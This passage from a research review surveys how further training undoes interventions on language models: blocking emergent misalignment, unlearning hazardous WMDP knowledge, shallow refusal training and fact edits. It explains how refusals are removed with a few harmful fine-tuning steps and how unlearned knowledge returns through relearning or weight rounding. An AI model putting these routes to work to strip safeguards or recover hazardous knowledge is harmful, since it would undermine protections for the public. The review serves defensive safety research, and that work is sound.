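For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Later layers receive the same input whatever the first number was, so changing that number cannot lower the loss. The loss therefore provides no gradient for strengthening the concept along v.

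One use is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

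The results differ from Lo and colleagues' largely because the training data rewarded different things. Their models could not do well without recognising place names, so training had to rebuild the concept. But a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming harmful in general, so it can still learn the task when the general tendency is blocked.

Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler version on a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, blocking one direction associated with misaligned answers. They trained the model on insecure code using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. Afterwards, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code almost as often, in 8.0% of cases compared with 10.4%.

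They think the model became misaligned because this was an easy way to reduce the loss. Before fine-tuning, pushing the activations in the misaligned direction lowered the loss on insecure code (slope −0.52), while pushing them in a random direction had almost no effect. But the misaligned direction also lowered the loss on secure code (slope −0.37), so much of the effect was not specific to insecure code.

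Opposing a direction during training can also increase the behavior it is meant to prevent. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of the same Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting the misaligned direction from its activations. Misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4%, and in a smaller Qwen model they rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting random directions did not raise them.

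Their explanation is that training compensated for the subtraction. Suppose the loss is lowest when the signal along the direction is 3, and the researcher subtracts 2. Training adjusts the weights to produce 5, which leaves 3 after the subtraction, and the signal stays at 5 once the subtraction stops. Concept ablation uses projection, which erases the signal whatever its size, so this result does not show that concept ablation would fail on the same data.

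Preventative steering reverses this arithmetic. If the researcher adds 3 to the signal during training, the weights don't need to produce any of it, and the signal disappears when the researcher stops adding it. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that the method also changed how models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait.

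### When another direction replaces the blocked one

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a projection. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on bad financial advice made 40% of its answers to unrelated test prompts misaligned. They searched layer 20 of 32 for features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one, and chose 20. In new training runs, they added to the loss

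λ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,₀)²

where zₖ is the activation of feature k, zₖ,₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ is the strength of the penalty. For features that weaken as misalignment grows, they reversed the sign of the difference. The penalty starts only when training pushes a feature past its original level in the harmful direction. With λ = 13,000, it reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six training topics, and the models still learned their tasks. Penalising random features did not help.

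The protection wore off with longer training. After two epochs with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty had stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then froze every layer after layer 20, but misalignment still came back. It disappeared when they replaced layer 20's activations on each generated token with those of the original model. The misaligned behaviour therefore depended on something in layer 20 other than the blocked features.

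A second search of that layer found 20 features with about 60% as much influence on misalignment as the original set. Blocking a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower during long training. Blocking larger sets also tended to interfere more with the task the model was supposed to learn.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tracked a replacement as it formed. They trained an image model to distinguish land birds from water birds on 2,066 pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird, so the model could use either the bird or the background to predict the label. They found the direction in the model's activations that separated the two backgrounds, and penalised the model when its answer depended on that direction.

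When the penalized direction was fixed, accuracy improved on birds in front of the wrong background, but the model began to represent the background along a different direction. Recomputing the direction every 100 training steps let the penalty follow the change. In a simplified linear model, Fel and colleagues showed that the new representation grows in proportion to the correlation between the concept and the remaining task error. Blocking useful information creates an error that causes a replacement to grow. Recomputing the direction works only if it happens faster than this growth.

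Projection can also leave a concept in a form that linear probes miss. Fel and colleagues used LEACE to remove the linear difference between the backgrounds at layer 9 while training the model. New linear probes at that layer scored 0.59 at identifying the background, where guessing gives 0.5, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes could identify the background again within two more layers.

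For example, suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for water backgrounds and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for land backgrounds. Each activation averages zero for both backgrounds, so a linear probe cannot tell water from land. But the product of the two activations is 1 for water and −1 for land, and later layers can use it to recover the background. Concept ablation fine-tuning also relies on linear projection, so it could have the same weakness.

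### Choosing where a function forms

Training can concentrate a function as well as spread it. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026), researchers reserved 16 of a model's 3,072 activation dimensions for chosen features during training. Probes limited to the other dimensions then became 4 to 18 percentage points less accurate at detecting those features, compared with a drop of 1.6 points for a feature without a reserved dimension. The other dimensions still held some information about the chosen features, so deleting the reserved dimensions might not remove the features.

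Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead used relearning to give a safeguard more redundancy. They found that suppressing a single direction was often enough to stop a model refusing harmful requests. Their method finds a direction that the model uses to refuse, then trains the model to refuse with that direction ablated. It repeats this with all the earlier directions still ablated, so the model has to learn a new way to refuse in each round. Across six types of jailbreak, attacks on the resulting models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. Those attacks all worked through the prompt, so they did not test whether the extra refusal directions would survive someone retraining the weights.

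## How unlearned knowledge returns under further training, and why

When a researcher ablates part of a network, further training has to rebuild the lost function in the parts that remain. Unlearning often leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, so further training has much less to rebuild. Unlearning methods have become better at preserving a model's other abilities, but a small amount of further training still reverses the effects of most methods.

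### How to train a model to forget

The most direct method is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. If π(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x, the method minimises

L = average of log π(x) over the forget set

The logarithm of the text's probability, log π(x), has no lower limit. Reducing the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the logarithm by 2.3, and so does reducing it from 0.0001 to 0.00001. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, and the damage spreads to other abilities. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) used gradient ascent to make a small Llama model forget a tenth of a set of facts, and its score for the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to zero.

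Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller changes as it succeeds. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and computes r, the text's current probability divided by the probability that the copy gives it. The loss is

L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log r)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. Differentiating this shows that NPO pushes log π(x) down 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) times as hard as gradient ascent does. At the start r = 1, so the two methods push equally hard. With β = 0.1, once the text has become ten billion times less probable, NPO pushes only 18% as hard. That sounds extreme, but a text of ten tokens gets there if each token becomes ten times less probable.

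Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the activations inside the model and leaves the output to follow. The developer picks a random direction u and a length c, then trains the model so that every token in the forget set produces an activation close to c·u at a chosen layer:

L = average of Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set

Here h(t) is the activation at token t. A second term penalises any change to the activations on the retain set. If the training works, later layers receive much the same meaningless vector whatever the hazardous text was about. These layers don't have to change, which is one reason to suspect they can still use the knowledge. A variant called Adaptive-RMU sets the length of the target according to the size of the original activations.

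### The ideal result and two benchmarks

Ideally, an unlearned model would match one retrained from random weights on the retain set alone. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, use such a model as their gold standard, which is practical because they study small image classifiers. Retraining a large language model takes about as much compute as the original training, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

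The ideal also assumes that someone can list the examples to remove. That is easy for one person's records but much harder for a subject such as virology, where no clear line separates harmless papers from dangerous ones. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) therefore distinguishes removing the influence of particular examples from removing a concept or ability wherever the model learned it. Of the two most common benchmarks, one tests the first kind of removal and the other tests the second.

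The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous abilities. It includes 1,273 four-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The knowledge needed to answer them is scattered through the pretraining data, so researchers rarely have a model retrained without it for comparison.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10%, called the forget set. Since the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them during fine-tuning, so researchers can produce the retrained reference model with little compute by repeating that short phase without the forget set. But facts from a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts that appeared many times in pretraining.

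### Telling recovery from reteaching

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly on material related to what it forgot, then measures how much performance returns. Quick recovery may only mean that the training taught the material from scratch, so the test needs a way to rule that out.

One solution is to give the retrained reference the same further training as the unlearned model. Siddiqui and colleagues' criterion is that the unlearned model should then be no more accurate on the forget set than the reference. Any extra accuracy must come from something unlearning left behind.

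Deeb and Roger's solution is to retrain the model on some forgotten facts and test it on independent ones, which does not require a reference model. One of their datasets pairs twentieth-century events with the years they happened. Teaching a model when one treaty was signed might restore its ability to answer questions of that form, but it provides no information about the year of an unrelated earthquake, so a model that had really lost that year could still only guess.

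### Results from 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Deeb and Roger found recovery of at least 88%, which ruled out reteaching as the main reason knowledge returned after unlearning with the methods of the time.

According to Ataee and Triantafillou, Hu and colleagues then recovered forgotten knowledge by training on benign data that was only loosely related to it. Further training could therefore undo unlearning by accident, as it could the safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues weakened with encyclopedia text.

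Zhang and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge without any training by storing the model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model smaller and faster. Suppose a weight was 0.312 before unlearning and 0.305 afterwards. If the compressed format can only hold multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.3 and the effect of unlearning on that weight disappears. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues attributed the recovery to small weight changes of this kind and suggested taking larger steps during unlearning.

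However, rounding a model's weights and retraining it are separate ways to recover unlearned knowledge. When Siddiqui and colleagues rounded the weights of their own image classifiers, accuracy on the forget set stayed at its post-unlearning level until about 8 bits per weight, when the whole model broke down. The same classifiers recovered easily under further training. The researchers suspect that language models are more vulnerable to rounding because they have far more weights, so unlearning changes each one less.

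### How methods perform in 2026

Newer methods have not solved the problem. Ataee and Triantafillou compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP, then gave 11 of the resulting 8-billion-parameter Llama models the same small amount of training on documents from the forget set. The table shows accuracy after unlearning and after relearning. Guessing gives about 0.25. General knowledge means the parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, that are not closely related to the hazardous topics.

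| Model | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.698 | 0.442 | 0.657 |
| RMU | 0.329 → 0.694 | 0.259 → 0.441 | 0.647 → 0.646 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 0.269 → 0.687 | 0.256 → 0.442 | 0.614 → 0.646 |
| NPO | 0.529 → 0.694 | 0.276 → 0.429 | 0.629 → 0.647 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.247 → 0.247 | 0.266 → 0.266 | 0.268 → 0.287 |

Averaged over the two hazardous subjects, RMU regained 0.27 in accuracy and Adaptive-RMU 0.30, which brought both almost back to their original accuracy. The gradient ascent model resisted relearning completely, but it had also lost nearly all its general knowledge (last column) and could no longer answer anything. Two other methods did similar damage, and three more barely changed the model, leaving nothing to relearn. None of the 11 models had forgotten the hazardous material, kept its general ability and then resisted retraining.

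The test did not include a model that had never learned the material, so reteaching may explain some of the recovery, but probably not much. After relearning, the RMU model answered about 465 more biology questions correctly, which is a lot to learn from a small sample of documents. Training also restored knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. Adaptive-RMU's accuracy on a short test of ordinary computer security had fallen from 0.75 to 0.30 after unlearning, and it returned to 0.75 after relearning. It seems more likely that training removed a broad obstruction than that it taught the model individual facts.

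Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for internal signs that could predict recovery. For each weight θ, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts:

F = average of (∂L/∂θ)²

A large value means that a slight change in the weight would noticeably affect how well the model predicts those texts. Unlearning with RMU changed the whole list of values by 7% on the forget texts and 0.2% on general text, while gradient ascent changed it by 4% and 15%. A large change on general text is therefore a useful warning that apparent resistance is really collapse.

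Across the 11 models, larger changes on the forget texts also went with greater recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). This correlation is easy to overinterpret, because a model can't regain much more than it lost. Five methods lowered the hazardous scores by different amounts without ruining the model, but the models then regained between 95% and 111% of the loss, so the methods hardly differed in how much stayed suppressed.

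The results varied between models. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model also collapsed under gradient ascent, but relearning raised its hazardous score by 0.17, so even a badly damaged model may still contain the knowledge. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, nearly every method left the hazardous scores close to where they started. Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one strength of relearning, and more training could have recovered more knowledge.

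#### A high score that did not last

BLADE, the method that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues propose, deals with the runaway loss of gradient ascent directly. For each token in the forget set, its loss is

max(0, τ log V − H)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is. Entropy is highest, at log V, when all tokens are equally probable. With τ = 0.7, the loss drops to zero as soon as the prediction reaches 70% of that maximum, and training leaves the token alone from then on. Between these forgetting steps, BLADE repairs any damage on the retain set.

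The unlearning by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did very well on TOFU. After they removed 10% of the authors from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.009, and its replies had a word overlap of 0.039 with the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.80 on a composite that also measures retained knowledge.

But the retrained reference, a model never trained on these authors, scored only 0.68 on the same composite. It gave the correct answers a probability of 0.116, and its replies had an overlap of 0.379 with them, presumably because a plausible guess shares many words with the truth. BLADE scored above this ideal because its replies matched the correct answers even less than the reference's did, and some were strings of meaningless tokens. In Kaleem's experiments, an unusually low probability for the right answer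 indicated that a model was suppressing a fact it still stored.

Fine-tuning on the forget set reduced BLADE's composite score by 69% on average, enough to take a score of 0.80 down to about 0.25. The strongest competing method lost 61%. These figures come from a single run in each setting, and the fine-tuning data contained the test answers, so much of the drop could come from teaching the model those answers again. Fine-tuning the retrained reference model in the same way would show how much. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues nevertheless accept that BLADE is vulnerable. They think it changes the model just enough to remove the knowledge from its output, with no margin of safety.

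### Training restores the strongest directions first

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation, based on the geometry of activations, for why so little training undoes so much unlearning. They recorded a Llama model's MLP activations on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones accounted for the rest.

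They then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component and how much of that movement relearning reversed. If o, u and r are the activation's positions along a component originally, after unlearning and after relearning, the recovery ratio is

(u − r)/(u − o)

An activation that starts at 10, drops to 2 and returns to 9.5 has recovered 7.5 of the 8 it lost, a ratio of 94%. Gradient ascent had mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change along minor components. The other unlearning methods tested showed the same pattern.

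A simplified calculation explains the difference. Suppose unlearning leaves an error e in the weight that reads one component, and the activation along that component is a. The output is then wrong by ea. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes e by −ηea² at each step, where η is the learning rate. If a² averages σ², the error shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ησ² per step, and after T steps the share that training has reversed is roughly

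1 − exp(−ησ²T)

Xiao and colleagues derive a formula of this form for recovery in a linear approximation of the network. If ησ²T = 3 for a dominant component, further training reverses 95% of the change unlearning made to it, but only 3% of the change to a component with a hundredth of the variance. Unlearning is itself a kind of training and mostly changes the same dominant components, where later training can most easily undo its effects.

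In this calculation, the minor components do eventually recover. With ten times as much training, the 3% figure rises to 26%. Xiao and colleagues also argue that some of these changes would survive even unlimited training, because minor components mostly hold details specific to one text, and training on other texts doesn't consistently push them toward recovery.

#### Moving the changes to minor components

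Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the strongest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss depends mainly on the minor components. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, retraining the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the other 20%, and recorded the highest smoothed score during relearning.

The table gives results for WMDP cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. MLP breaking trains MLP outputs to stop pointing in their original directions. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) filters common directions out of each weight update. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) trains the model towards weights that keep the loss low even after small disturbances.

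| Method | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 |

CIR made a large difference and MCU alone made little, but adding MCU to CIR reduced the rise during relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that improvement is an artefact, because the version without MCU started at 20.2%, below the level of guessing. MCU still helped, though less, in a fairer comparison where both models started near 24%. Relearning brought the version without MCU to 38.9% and the version with it to 32.6%.

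Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as inconsistent. When combined with CIR, SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity, but MCU did better on biology (26.4% after relearning, against 31.4% for SAM) and on the events-and-years dataset (30.9% against 36.9%). In the cybersecurity test, all three versions that used CIR kept the model's MMLU score within half a point of the original's 65.1%, so their resistance to relearning did not come from a collapse in the model's general ability. This is a clear advance on the methods in Ataee and Triantafillou's comparison.

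To check that the dominant components matter, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random components instead. Accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. They also tried a stronger attack that trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. With CIR and MCU, accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%, whereas a model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered completely. An attacker who had the original model would not need this attack, but it is a demanding test of the defence.

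The main weakness is the small number of questions. The cybersecurity set has 203 and the biology set 144, so the held-out fifths contain only about 41 and 29. A different split could easily change differences of a few points between the best methods.

### Erased knowledge that is still visible in the weights

Researchers have to infer what a large model's weights contain from its behaviour or from probes. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough to read directly. They trained these networks on logical formulas made of clauses, such as "x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄, or x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈". Each clause stands for a concept, and a trained network stores it as a recognisable group of large weights in the first layer.

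The researchers removed the network's ability to detect one clause, using either gradient ascent or a task vector. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to do the unwanted task better, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. They chose settings that stopped the network from detecting that clause at all but preserved its ability to detect the others.

The clause was still in the weights after erasure. Kodama and colleagues compared the relevant weights before and after erasure using cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), so 0 means no change in direction. The distance averaged at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and at most 0.017 after the task vector was applied. Suppose a neuron adds up four inputs, each with weight 1, and responds when the total exceeds 3.9. Lowering each weight to 0.97 gives a total of 3.88, so the neuron no longer responds to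 the clause, even though its weights still point in the same direction.

Training on the target clause brought detection back to 80% in a median of 7 epochs after gradient ascent and 10 after the task vector. Training on only the other clauses also restored detection to that level within 60 epochs in 46% of cases after gradient ascent and 83% after the task vector. Reteaching can't explain these recoveries, because the training data did not contain the target clause. Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one, was the only method tested that resisted everything except training on the target clause.

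Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why erased clauses return when a model is retrained on other clauses. Erasure might be so slight that almost any disturbance undoes it, or the retraining might move the weights back toward their original values. To decide between these, they measured how much of the weights' movement during retraining lay along the line between the erased and original weights. When they retrained task-vector models on unrelated clauses, 96% to 100% of the movement lay along this line. For a clause of four variables, movement in a random direction would average about 42%. They conclude that training tends to restore the original encoding.

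This rules out random drift, but the measure ignores which way along the line the weights moved, so only the return of detection shows that they moved back. The weights for the other clauses shifted by similar amounts and along similarly straight lines, so much of the movement may have been a general rescaling that happened to bring the target clause back above its threshold. Kodama and colleagues propose no remedy, and they leave open how far the result applies to large models.

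### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues found the same kind of recovery in larger networks, and they had a proper reference for comparison. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then tried to remove 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier recognises typical aeroplanes whether or not it was trained on those particular pictures, so forgetting typical ones would have no measurable effect.

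A model retrained without the 500 pictures classified about half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reached roughly the same level, so they looked successful. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the models further on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. The retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed at about 50%, while that of several unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the further training used new pictures instead, so training on familiar data appears to help.

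The best predictor of recovery was the distance between the original weights θ and the unlearned weights θ′,

‖θ − θ′‖ = √Σ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)²

Models whose weights had moved only a short distance during unlearning recovered almost completely, and those whose weights had moved further generally resisted better. Siddiqui and colleagues also mixed the original model's weights with those of the retrained model and of the unlearned models, in varying proportions, and tested each mixture. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original model and the retrained one, but not between the original and the most vulnerable unlearned models. Whether accuracy collapsed was a less reliable predictor of resistance than distance.

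Siddiqui and colleagues used the finding to design two simple remedies. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. Weight Dist Reg adds a term to the loss that rewards moving away from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, including TAR, a defence designed for language models that gave no extra protection here. However, the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy on new pictures, which they regard as a basic tension that future work would have to ease.

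Distance between the weights can't be the whole explanation. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves the weights without changing what the network computes, so a model can be far from the original and still contain all of its knowledge. Adding noise probably works because it destroys information that training on the retain set does not restore. With enough noise, the method would amount to retraining from random weights, which takes the compute that unlearning is meant to save.

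In Xiao and colleagues' calculation, the share of a change that training reverses depends on the strength of the direction, not on the size of the change, so moving twice as far along a dominant component would not help. But random noise spreads over all directions, most of which are minor, so the two accounts may describe the same effect. Measuring which directions in Siddiqui and colleagues' models still differ from the original after relearning would test this.

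## How later fine-tuning undoes safety training and model edits

Unlike unlearning, which removes something from a model, safety training adds a behavior, most often refusing harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can undo safety training too, sometimes within a few steps.

### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining that text opening with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore look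 successful after changing little more than how a reply begins.

To see whether it had changed anything else, Qi and colleagues compared the two models' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is a product,

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

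Lowering the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the whole answer 500 times less likely if the second factor stays the same. But anything that raises the first factor back up makes the answer likely again.

Standard training methods do little to change the second factor. Example replies written by people don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it stops producing harmful openings early in training, which leaves nothing further for the ratings to correct.

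This makes refusals easy to train away. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where safety training had made the harmful text least probable, so most of the update affected the tokens that the refusals depended on. Harmless data can also weaken refusals. Fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised the share of harmful answers to 23.4% in the Llama model but hardly affected a Gemma model.

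Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trained the Llama model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. When they then supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful content 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1% before this training. The model also stayed safer than before when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

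The second remedy limits how far fine-tuning can change the opening tokens. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability in the original safety-trained model. The method multiplies the usual update for that token by

2/(1 + rᵝ)

For the second to fifth tokens β is 2, so a token that has become three times as probable gets only 20% of the usual update. After the fifth token β is 0.1, and a token with the same increase gets 95%. With this limit, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also learned to summarise conversations almost as well as it did without the limit. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method. It doesn't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them with a different loss.

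A model can keep giving a harmful answer even though its activations still contain the information needed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of harmful answers. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the longer the answer had run. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request and reaches a decision before replying. The safety-relevant difference from an untreated model is spread over that assessment instead of the opening words.

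### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. They claim that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour with further training. They divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour faster if fine-tuning has moved it further away.

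Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that gives a token the probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Lowering the training loss is then the same as storing the training data in fewer bits. Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on a huge pretraining set D₁, a much smaller safety set D₂ and a still smaller third set D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses the first two sets less well. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are these losses, their theorem says that, up to a constant factor,

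|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a set. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger, the safety set suffers about 10,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The size ratio alone does not produce this result. Suppose the pretraining set has 990 texts, the safety set has 10, and no text resembles any other. Adding 10 new texts lowers every old text's share of the total by the same 1%, so each needs an extra 0.014 bits, whichever set it came from. The theorem also assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

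A second difficulty is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. In practice, the pretraining data is absent during later fine-tuning, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Pretraining can still affect the outcome through the weights it produced, but the theorem doesn't describe that process.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning. They trained later snapshots on the output of earlier ones (backwards) and earlier snapshots on the output of later ones (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). Going backwards may be easier, but the output of early snapshots might also be easier to predict.

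To test rebound, they first trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, or on safe replies, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe replies scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. Scores also fell more steeply at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The second round of training directly rewarded the opposite behaviour, so the models may have been learning the new data rather than returning to earlier behaviour. A model that assigns the new data a very low probability has a larger loss and usually gets larger updates. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which accepts the elasticity theory, likewise links the reversal to examples with large gradients. Larger updates alone would not explain why the models ended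 up worse. More training on reviews of any kind may have made it easier for them to learn to write negative ones. A better test would use later training data unrelated to the behaviour.

### Whether edited facts survive

Research on editing facts in a model, such as changing Honus Wagner's sport to basketball, comes close to such a test. Some editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, calculate a weight change for layers that seem to store the fact. Others, including MEND and MALMEN, train a second network to produce the change.

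Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it in four ways. They removed any training text that shared keywords with the facts. Edited facts were generally less durable than facts from pretraining. The model retained about 80% of a set of unedited facts after editing, and fine-tuning hardly changed that figure. Durability also depended on the editing method. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning, while ROME's lasted best when the fine-tuning data consisted of short factual sentences like the ones used for editing.

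One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The table shows the model's most probable answers.

| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 0.258, Nokia 0.201 |
| After the edit | Apple 0.992, Nokia 0.004 |
| After 0.4 epochs of fine-tuning | Apple 0.297, Intel 0.179 |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 0.247, Nokia 0.147 |

The model assigned the edited answer a far higher probability than it had ever assigned the original, yet it lost the edit within two epochs of fine-tuning. So a high probability just after an edit is a poor guide to how long the edit will last.

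The model's answer changed to another technology company rather than back to "Microsoft", and Wen and Zhang found the same tendency across their other edits. This counts against a strong version of elasticity, in which further training restores what the model knew before. General associations from pretraining seem to survive, even though the particular fact may not. Wen and Zhang think ROME had effectively erased the old answer.

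Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this on a larger scale, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The share of edits that survived varied widely. After 100 edits with MEMIT, fine-tuning all the weights lowered the success rate from 99% to 98% in GPT-J, but from 86% to 23% in Llama 2. Fine-tuning usually removed more of the edits made with AlphaEdit, a newer method that changes the weights only in directions that hardly affect the model's other knowledge. Cheng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions freely because doing so doesn't increase the loss.

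They also saw that when fine-tuning erased an edit, the model sometimes gave a third answer instead of returning to the original one. One model first answered that Laurent Cars worked in "Paris", was edited to say Philadelphia, and answered "London" after fine-tuning. Another edit, which had moved the origin of an Indian television programme to Poland, did revert to "India". Some edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these edits had conflicted with other edits that the fine-tuning removed.

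Edits and unlearning seem fragile partly because they change the model only slightly. Editing shifted the model's activations only slightly, mostly from the edited layers onwards, while fine-tuning shifted them much more and in almost unrelated directions. Edits that later disappeared had caused smaller shifts than edits that lasted. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly found that unlearned models recovered most easily when their weights had moved only a short distance.

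Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning does not guarantee that an edit will keep working. In Wen and Zhang's tests, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones when fine-tuning changed only the layers after the 40th of 48, far from the edit. But when Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers of Llama 2 and trained all the others, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 91% when they trained every layer. They explain that training fewer layers changes each one more, which disrupts edits that depend on several layers working together. The two experiments differ in many ways, including that Wen and Zhang edited one fact at a time in a single layer.

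### Fifteen defences and four templates

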